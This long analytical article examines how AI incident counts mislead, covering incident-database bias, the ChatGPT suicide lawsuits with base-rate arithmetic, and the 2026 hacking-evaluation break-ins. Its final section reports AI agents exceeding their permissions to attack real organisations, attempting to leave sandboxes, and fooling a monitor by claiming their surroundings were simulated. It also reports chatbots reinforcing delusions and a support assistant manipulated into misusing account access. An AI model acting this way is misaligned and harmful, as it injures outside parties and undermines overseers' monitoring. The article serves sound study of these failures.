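The AIID's editors guard against this by attaching later stories to the original entry, and Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates before counting. Neither precaution helps when publicity uncovers a separate, older failure. There is often time for this to happen. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date a database gave an incident was typically about four months after the harm began.

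Bias may also affect who gets named. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious AI use in the pooled data, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. If sources identify famous tools more readily than obscure ones, famous developers will be overrepresented in the rest.

Earlier changes in the number of AIID reports are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found fewer reports in 2022, which it attributes to a limitation in data collection, and a surge of reports related to ChatGPT in 2023. ChatGPT's use and fame had both grown since its release in November 2022.

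Fame could also reduce coverage. If journalists lose interest in routine failures, as Trout and colleagues suspect, an ordinary mistake by the most widely used chatbot may get less coverage than the same mistake by a new rival.

Neither the AIID's guide nor the studies by Mengesha, Allmendinger and Trout and their colleagues measure how much notoriety changes one developer's count relative to another's. A researcher could test this directly with the AIID's records by picking a widely publicised failure and counting how many of that developer's older failures contributors submitted in the six months before it and the six months after. The same counts for rival developers would show whether contributors had become more active overall. If only the notorious developer's count rose, publicity would be the likely reason, because a recent change in its product could not have caused failures that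 had already happened. A researcher could also take entries that at first mentioned only "a chatbot" and check how often editors later added each developer's name.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends over time instead of totals, because a constant bias then cancels out. If a database always contains 5% of a developer's incidents, a doubling of entries reflects a doubling of incidents. But a scandal can raise that share from 5% to 10%, which doubles the entries even if the number of incidents stays the same. The method is therefore least reliable just after a developer comes under suspicion.

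### How much bias would erase a difference

Even without measuring the bias, a researcher can work out how large it would have to be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends two methods for using AI incident databases to compare systems with different levels of automation. Researchers can also use these methods to compare developers.

The first, which the economist Charles Manski developed, puts bounds on the effect the missing data could have. Suppose two developers, A and B, have systems that are used equally, and a database lists 60 incidents for A and 20 for B, a ratio of 3. The true ratio is lowest if all the unreported incidents are B's and highest if they are all A's.

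| Share of all incidents unreported | Unreported incidents | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 33% | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 80 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 90% | 720 | 0.08 | 39 |

If at least a third of all incidents are missing, A and B could be equally safe. AI incident databases probably miss far more than that, so bounds calculated without further assumptions will rarely show which developer is safer.

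Suppose a database lists 60 incidents for developer A and 20 for developer B. A researcher can narrow the range of possible true counts by assuming limits on the share of incidents that the database includes. If that share is between 10% and 30% for each developer, A had between 200 and 600 incidents and B had between 67 and 200. The true ratio of A's incidents to B's is then between 1 and 9. To conclude that A had more incidents, the researcher would need evidence that the share of A's incidents in the database is less than three times the share of B's.

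The second method, the E-value, is for confounding. It gives the minimum strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain away an observed rate ratio, RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 3, this is 3 + √6, or about 5.45. The factor would have to be at least 5.45 times as common in A's use as in B's and make an incident at least 5.45 times as likely. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. For example, two equally safe systems would have a ratio of 3 if a task that made an incident 5.45 times as likely accounted for all of A's use but only 18% of B's.

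Two general-purpose chatbots seem unlikely to differ this much in use, but a companion app for lonely teenagers and a coding assistant might.

An E-value of 5.45 does not account for missing reports, though it may make the result look robust. The threefold difference in reporting in the invented funnel would alone produce a ratio of 3. An analyst who reports only the E-value therefore leaves out what may be the bigger problem.

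### What the new reporting laws require

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the databases less dependent on news coverage. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would call serious.

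California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires only a handful of frontier AI developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither law requires public disclosure of the reports. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

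These laws give every covered company the same duty to report, which is better than relying on journalists to notice incidents. But, as with car makers, companies that monitor their systems more closely will have more to report. The events covered in California and New York should also be rare, so if one developer reports two in a year and another reports none, the difference is weak evidence about which is safer.

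A fair comparison also requires usage figures. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from their customers, and work with AI developers to track how much those customers use AI. Insurers could then calculate incident rates for similar businesses. Customers would still have to report failures consistently, and a business that fears a higher premium may not report small ones.

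### What the databases were built for

The databases' defenders can fairly reply that the databases are mainly meant to record what can go wrong, which doesn't require representative entries. Atherton and McGregor describe the AIID as strongest as a map of documented events, public claims and institutional responses. They warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias. McGregor also co-wrote the papers by Mengesha and colleagues and by Trout and colleagues, so some of the sharpest criticism of raw counts comes from within the project.

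The AI Incident Database's (AIID) counts by company can change without any new incidents, because editors merge duplicate names and correct old labels. Atherton and McGregor add that a company may have a high count because it has a broad range of products or because a label was overused in the past. They also caution that a sector or country with no entries may still have had incidents.

A biased database can still provide a minimum count of failures, if every entry describes a real and separate case. A single entry can also point to a defect. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts showed that a support assistant with the power to change account details can be talked into misusing that power. Any company with a similar assistant can test for this weakness without knowing how often such attacks happen or whether Meta suffers more of them than its rivals.

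## ChatGPT and suicide: cases gathered around one chatbot

The lawsuits over suicides linked to ChatGPT grew out of a case against another company, Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026), her suit set off a wave of others. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed Garcia's suit and soon represented five more families against Character.AI.

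Tech Justice Law began preparing a case against OpenAI in the summer of 2025. On 26 August, it and the law firm Edelson sued on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16. The lawyers had built the suit largely on their findings about Character.AI. According to their petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November. They told the court they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants".

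This was a look-back review that considered only ChatGPT, and there is nothing improper about that. Lawyers who have already hired experts on one product naturally look for other people harmed by it. Support groups such as the Human Line Project also collect accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative.

Press coverage helps families recognise a possible case. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Such a case is discovered only if somebody reads the chat history. Relatives who have heard about ChatGPT have a reason to look there, but relatives of someone who used a little-known chatbot may never check.

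### The lawsuits in late 2026

| Date | Suits in the California litigation against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1 |
| 6 November 2025 | 8 |
| 3 February 2026 | 12 |
| 1 December 2026 | 33 |

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives the latest figure of 33 suits, all handled by one judge, Ethan Schulman. Not all of them concern suicides. Of the first eight, five concerned deaths, and the other three were brought by living plaintiffs who blamed ChatGPT for delusions. The suits are also dated by when lawyers filed them, so the dates don't show when the harm occurred.

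States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. Suicide is only one of the harms they list. The eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the complaints are not eight independent findings.

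Garcia's case never reached a verdict. She and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. In October she and three other sets of plaintiffs dropped their suits for good, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that, by 25 October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

### How many suicides to expect without any effect

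The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. At the worldwide rate, a population of that size would have

850,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 76,500 suicides a year,

or almost 1,500 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Rates of 5 and 15 per 100,000 would give 42,500 and 127,500.

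If 1 in 100 of those 76,500 people had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, there would be 765 such chat histories a year. Lawyers and journalists could find dozens of them even if the chatbot had not changed any outcome. The number of cases is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 765 additional deaths a year, far more than the lawsuits cover. Such a small change would be hard to detect in national suicide statistics. A 1% decrease would prevent as many deaths, but nobody could identify the people saved.

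ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in ways that both raise and lower the number of suicides expected among them. They include few young children, who very rarely die by suicide, so their rate should be higher. They probably also include relatively few very old people, who have high rates in many countries, and this lowers it. The expected number also depends on where users live, because rates vary by country. The American rate is about 14 per 100,000.

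Mental distress could have a larger effect. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress. These figures suggest that people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot are at higher risk than other users before it answers, although they do not show that distressed people are more likely to use AI. Epidemiologists call this kind of existing difference in risk confounding by indication. For example, people who take antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who do not, partly because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already depressed.

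### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives the best-known figure on suicidal users. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Out of 850 million users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same people may show such signs in more than one week.

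The figure counts users who are in danger, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. It is also hard to measure, because these events are so rare that, as OpenAI warns, small differences in method can change the result considerably. OpenAI also says that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will raise some false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 non-suicidal users, those errors would come to about 0.05% of all users, a third of the published figure. It would also miss people who hide their intentions.

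OpenAI also estimated that new safeguards and an updated GPT-5 model had cut the rate of undesired ChatGPT replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, counting a reply as undesired if it did not fully meet OpenAI's own standard. Clinicians who compared replies in 630 difficult conversations found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

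OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. These rates can show whether a model has improved on hard cases, but not how many of the 1.3 million people received a bad answer.

### Estimating the trend from 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who talk about suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's figures with data on use:

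1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months by assuming steady growth.
2. They divided by OpenAI's share of web traffic to include other chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave 34 million American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week.
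4. They assumed that 60% of those conversations got an undesired response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of undesired responses rose because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm.

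The totals are much less reliable than the trend. The percentages in the last step come from OpenAI's difficult test conversations, so 4 million is probably too high. The American share is also uncertain. The lawyers' petition to the Superior Court of California cites 67.7 million American users out of more than 700 million in August 2025, which is about 10% rather than 18%. Using 10% would cut both years' totals by almost half but leave the percentage change between them the same.

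Other assumptions do affect the trend. All of the improvement comes from the last five months of 2025, and the estimate assumes that every company improved as much as OpenAI. If rival chatbots did not improve at all, and ChatGPT improved only by the 52% that clinicians found, undesired responses would rise to about 6 million, or 2.5 times the 2024 figure. That is still less than the threefold rise in exposure, but not by much. OpenAI published only one figure for the share of users in danger, so the estimate would miss any change in that share between the two years.

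Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, though these factors were rough guesses. This gave a 58.6% probability of "mitigating", a 9.8% probability that harm per conversation was rising, and a 31.6% probability that the data could not settle the question.

News reports are a poor check on this estimate. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories. That count is too low, since the petition alone lists five deaths in suits filed by November 2025.

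### Whether ChatGPT harms more users than its rivals

In their petition, the lawyers emphasise that the first eight cases all involve GPT-4o and harm that began in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs blame the model's design, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users. They say these features made people dependent on the chatbot and reinforced dangerous thoughts.

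The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model from May 2024 to August 2025, so most ChatGPT users who came to harm in that period, for whatever reason, would have been using it. California courts also coordinate suits that share questions of fact or law, which gives lawyers a reason to group similar cases. The petition cites a report that 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT, and that popularity could explain ChatGPT's prominence even if it were no more dangerous than other chatbots.

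The April 2025 starting point is more interesting because GPT-4o had been the standard model for almost a year by then. If the lawyers searched equally hard for earlier cases and found none, a change to the product that spring would be a plausible cause. But they may instead have chosen cases that fitted a theory about such a change. OpenAI could test these explanations by applying the same standard to random samples of conversations from before and after April.

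Character.AI faced fewer of these lawsuits than OpenAI, but more per user. In November 2025 the two organisations had six suits pending against Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users that year. The eight suits against OpenAI concerned ChatGPT, which had about 850 million weekly users.

| | Suits | Users | Suits per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 6 | 45 million | 13 |
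| ChatGPT | 8 | 850 million | 0.9 |

Character.AI had 14 times as many lawsuits per user as ChatGPT, and the gap would be wider if both figures counted monthly users. This does not show that its characters were 14 times as dangerous, because the lawyers had been investigating Character.AI for longer and the app was popular with teenagers, whose deaths may be more likely to lead to lawsuits.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suits by describing its protections for young users as "industry-leading" and saying it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Wanting industry-wide rules is reasonable, since the lawsuits cannot show that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals. But OpenAI would also need comparative data to show that its protections are better.

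Giving several chatbots the same test avoids the problem of searching for failures in some more than others. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, describes a test of 29 mental-health chatbots, none of which met a full standard for responding to a crisis. In another test, a health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. Inadequate responses are therefore not limited to one product. Such tests may still miss failures that develop over months of conversation, and they go out of date quickly. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce behaviour from 2025 described in a suit by Kentucky's attorney general, but Character.AI had since added safety measures and its chatbots no longer responded that way.

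Health records could document real harm, but researchers need a comparison group to tell whether chatbots contributed to it. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a review of records at a large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychosis in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of the patients affected, 61% were having their first episode. Researchers would also have to know how much similar patients used chatbots without getting worse. The analysis in Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, has the same problem. It found that chatbots often reinforced delusions, but it drew on users already known to be delusional, so it cannot show how often chatbots do this to everyone else.

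Neither the medical-centre review nor the tests compare suicide rates between users of different chatbots. Coroners could begin by checking a random sample of suicides for conversations with any chatbot, whether or not the family suspected that one was involved. Researchers could then compare the chatbot use of those who died with that of living people of similar age and mental health. Random sampling would find users of obscure chatbots as readily as users of ChatGPT, though deleted histories and privacy laws would leave gaps.

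### Whether a chatbot contributed to one death

A family can argue that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death without knowing how many others died. The main evidence is the person's complete chat history and what else was happening in their life. A reply that encourages someone to die is evidence against the chatbot even if it is the only such reply ever recorded.

Tech Justice Law (2026) makes this kind of case about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and police found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to The San Francisco Focal, they also allege that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. The chat history can confirm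 or refute much of this. The failure to find another cause is weaker evidence, because families and police may not know what a teenager was going through.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI disputed that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families reply that dangerous design choices are product defects. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's filters have sometimes let through content they should have blocked. This general admission makes the families' allegations more plausible, but it does not establish what happened in any particular conversation.

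Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Moen explains that Conway treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before a final ruling on either question.

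Chat histories are also open to selection, because a long one may contain thousands of messages and either side can choose the worst or best of them. Experts who know that the user died may also judge an ambiguous reply more harshly, which is unblinded classification. Reviewers could instead read complete histories mixed with those of distressed users who survived, stopping before anything that reveals the outcome. Even then they would sometimes disagree, as the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

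Statistics on many users could not settle an individual case either. If ChatGPT multiplied its users' suicide rate by RR, the share of their suicides due to it would be, on the simplest assumptions,

(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

With a 10% increase in risk, RR is 1.1 and the share is about 9%. The calculation does not identify which deaths make up that 9%, so a court would still need the chat histories and other evidence about each person. ChatGPT could also prevent more suicides than it causes and still have contributed to the death of a particular user.

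### What other companies would have to publish

To compare chatbots, researchers would need each company's number of users by age, the time those users spend in conversation, and the share who show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Companies would have to use the same definitions and say how many such conversations their detectors miss and how many others they wrongly flag. Outside clinicians would have to grade random samples of real replies without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them. Companies should also report how they learn of users' deaths.

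The only company that publishes such figures can easily come under suspicion. OpenAI's 0.15% led to headlines about more than a million suicidal users, while a rival that publishes nothing gives reporters no number to cite. Better detection makes the problem worse, because a company that improves its detector to find 90% of suicidal users instead of 50% will publish a figure 80% higher, although nobody is in greater danger.

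When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to add up the harm in the AI Incident Database's matching entries, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was for OpenAI's disclosure.

A company's admissions can also be used against it in court. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's own account of a separate security incident. The admissions are just as relevant as evidence, but using them this way gives other companies a reason to stay silent. Regulators could remove much of the advantage of silence by requiring every large chatbot company to publish the same figures on the same day.

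## The 2026 break-ins during AI security tests: who searched and what they found

During tests of how well AI models can hack, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Most of these incidents went unnoticed until somebody looked for them. In the chatbot lawsuits, lawyers had extended their search from one company to another. This time, several organisations searched their own records in the summer of 2026, and suspicion shifted as they published the results.

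### The order of discovery

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Good Morning America reports that OpenAI described the break-in at the time as the first of its kind.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic published them on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred across six of those runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

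All three incidents came from tests built by Irregular, a security-testing firm. A set-up mistake had left the models with internet access they should not have had. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models in the same testing environment, and OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident the same week, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

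Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*).

The following totals include only the incidents in these announcements, so they leave out one at a British government institute that involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

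| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 July | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 August | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 September | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 September | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

OpenAI looked worst for nine days, and Anthropic has looked worst since then, but the incidents happened in a different order. Anthropic's four began in January, and Google's three happened in May. All seven had taken place by the time Anthropic began its review on 23 July, but none was publicly known. OpenAI's case may still have been the first in which models escaped from a sealed test environment.

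On 30 July the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that this was becoming "something of a pattern", and Fortune (2026) called Anthropic the second major AI lab that month to disclose such hacks. Both were right about the disclosures, but the pattern of incidents was older and involved more companies.

The totals also depend on what is counted. Anthropic has more incidents than OpenAI, but far fewer agents were involved in them. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. OpenAI's Hugging Face case counts as one incident, but about 700 AI agents took part in it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that the OpenAI agent also accessed four other public services during the same test.

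### Who else searched

Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. OpenAI had learned of both its new cases from the organisations running the tests. It said on 4 August that it would review how it manages tests by outside firms, but its statement doesn't give the number of past runs, if any, that it searched. Martin's report on Meta and Sabin's on Google don't give a number for those companies either.

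METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in a security update on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

A search that finds no incidents is hard to interpret without the number of runs reviewed. Anthropic's first search found one incident per 47,000 runs. A developer with the same incident rate that reviewed 10,000 comparable runs would have an 81% chance of finding none. A developer that has announced neither a search nor an incident may have had no incidents or may not have searched.

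### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The models in these runs also had internet access, and one transcript contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had found at most three-quarters of the incidents. The fourth was not among the 141,006 runs in that search, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it.

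Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

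This is much better evidence than the first search, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the miss rate. A scan with a 70% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The people who designed the scan also knew what the four incidents looked like. A better test would have outsiders plant various kinds of invented incidents among the transcripts and measure how many the scan finds.

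An AI reviewer may also miss some models' incidents more often than others'. Anthropic tested a separate monitoring system on the transcript of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It classified the rest as harmless because Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads the reasoning will therefore find fewer incidents from models that justify their actions persuasively, even if it searches all models' transcripts equally. The wider scan did find the Mythos 5 incident.

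The scan also does not rule out lesser failures. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models had exploited various faults in the isolation of its internal tests, though without compromising any outside system.

### Irregular as the suspect

Across the four companies, nine incidents came from Irregular's tests. After Anthropic's second search, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the problem was the testing supply chain, not four independent model failures.

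The nine incidents are not equally good evidence for this. Irregular reviewed its logs after working with Anthropic on the problem, then notified its other clients. That review could find only incidents in Irregular's tests, just as the search of Ben Geen's shifts could find only his patients. So the five incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google cannot show that Irregular's tests went wrong more often than other firms' tests.

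Anthropic's incidents are more informative because the company's first search covered hacking tests in general and began before anyone suspected Irregular. If every run carried the same risk and Irregular had supplied half of the 141,006 runs, the probability of all three incidents occurring in its tests would be 1 in 8. If it had supplied a tenth, the probability would be 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's reports do not give the actual share.

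The wider scan strengthens the case because it covered far more than Irregular's tests and found no comparable incident elsewhere. But most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which a model had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so the total overstates how many chances there were for such an incident. A fair comparison would use only hacking tests in which the model could reach the internet, and would count runs and incidents for each firm that supplied the tests.

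Confounding could also explain part of the cluster. Irregular specialises in hacking tests. Anthropic describes these tests as unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Developers run them many thousands of times. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. A firm that runs many of the riskiest tests for several of the largest developers will have many incidents even if it is as careful as its competitors.

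The faults in the tests are the best evidence against Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available, and that an invented company in one test shared its name with a real web domain. Engineers can confirm such faults without counting incidents, just as investigators of the English neonatal ward no longer had to rely on the run of deaths once they knew that the milk formula had changed.

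Irregular was only partly responsible. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and it had told Claude in its own instructions that there was no internet access. Sabin cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

The open connection also cannot explain why so few runs went wrong (fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, according to Irregular). Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have exploited the poorly protected site. But models with that ability may still have differed in how readily they attacked a real site. Irregular could test this by publishing the number of runs and incidents for each model in the faulty environment.

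Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios and the fourth from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular said its audit was still under way and promised a paper on safer testing.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face case or in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test, and staff then reviewed all 122 runs of that test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs, the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

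| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Unlike the totals in the press, these figures include the number of runs for each model, and AISI searched every model's runs. AISI ran the test before Anthropic disclosed the incident involving Mythos 5, so that disclosure cannot have prompted the test. If the ten runs had been distributed at random among the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance that at least nine would be Mythos 5 runs would have been about 1 in 58.

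That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run with unsanctioned actions also reused an access token left by another company's agent. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs, that alone would have raised its rate.

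Models took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs, at least 800 times the rate that Irregular gives for its incidents. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a gap this large suggests that the design of a test can affect the number of incidents far more than the choice of developer does.

### The reconstruction

Anthropic later tested eight of its models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the models faced a hacking exercise that they could not solve by attacking only the permitted targets, and Anthropic measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action. In another, the models worked on ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their environment.

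| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the environment in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Here every model faced the same kind of situation, so unequal searching cannot explain the results. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than any other Claude model, including the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Together with AISI's figures, this is good evidence that Mythos 5 really was more prone to cause harm in such tests than the other Claude models.

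The exercise is weaker evidence about how the models compare in general, because Anthropic modelled it on the incidents at Irregular and AISI, and Mythos 5 was involved in both. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of incident can matter. Researchers restarted three of the original transcripts just before a harmful step and recorded how often each of nine models declined to continue. Mythos 5 declined least often on its own transcript, about 23% of the time, and Opus 4.7 declined least often on its own, about 17% of the time. The third transcript came from an unreleased research model, which almost never declined when restarted on it.

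Some of this comes from how the researchers chose the restarting points. The original model was known to have gone ahead at each one, so that model started at a disadvantage. The comparison between other models also changed with the transcript. Opus 5 always declined on the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never on the research model's, where it did worse than Mythos 5.

In the coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its environment in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, yet Anthropic wrote in its caption that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to do so. Readers who already suspect Mythos 5 could easily overlook the discrepancy.

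Anthropic got the 82% figure by using an automated system that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the company does not know how often similar conditions arise in practice. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody in real hacking tests. In every run with severe harm, the model had also treated the situation as fake in some way, and the reconstruction was in fact fake.

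Only Claude models took part, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude is more dangerous than its competitors. Anthropic also built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and none of the released Claude models carried out the attack. This does not show that Claude is safer than OpenAI's models, because a test modelled on a competitor's failure may favour Claude for the same reason that one modelled on Mythos 5's failure may count against Mythos 5.

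### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On 30 July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise. By 31 August it was blaming both poor operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it identified the alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

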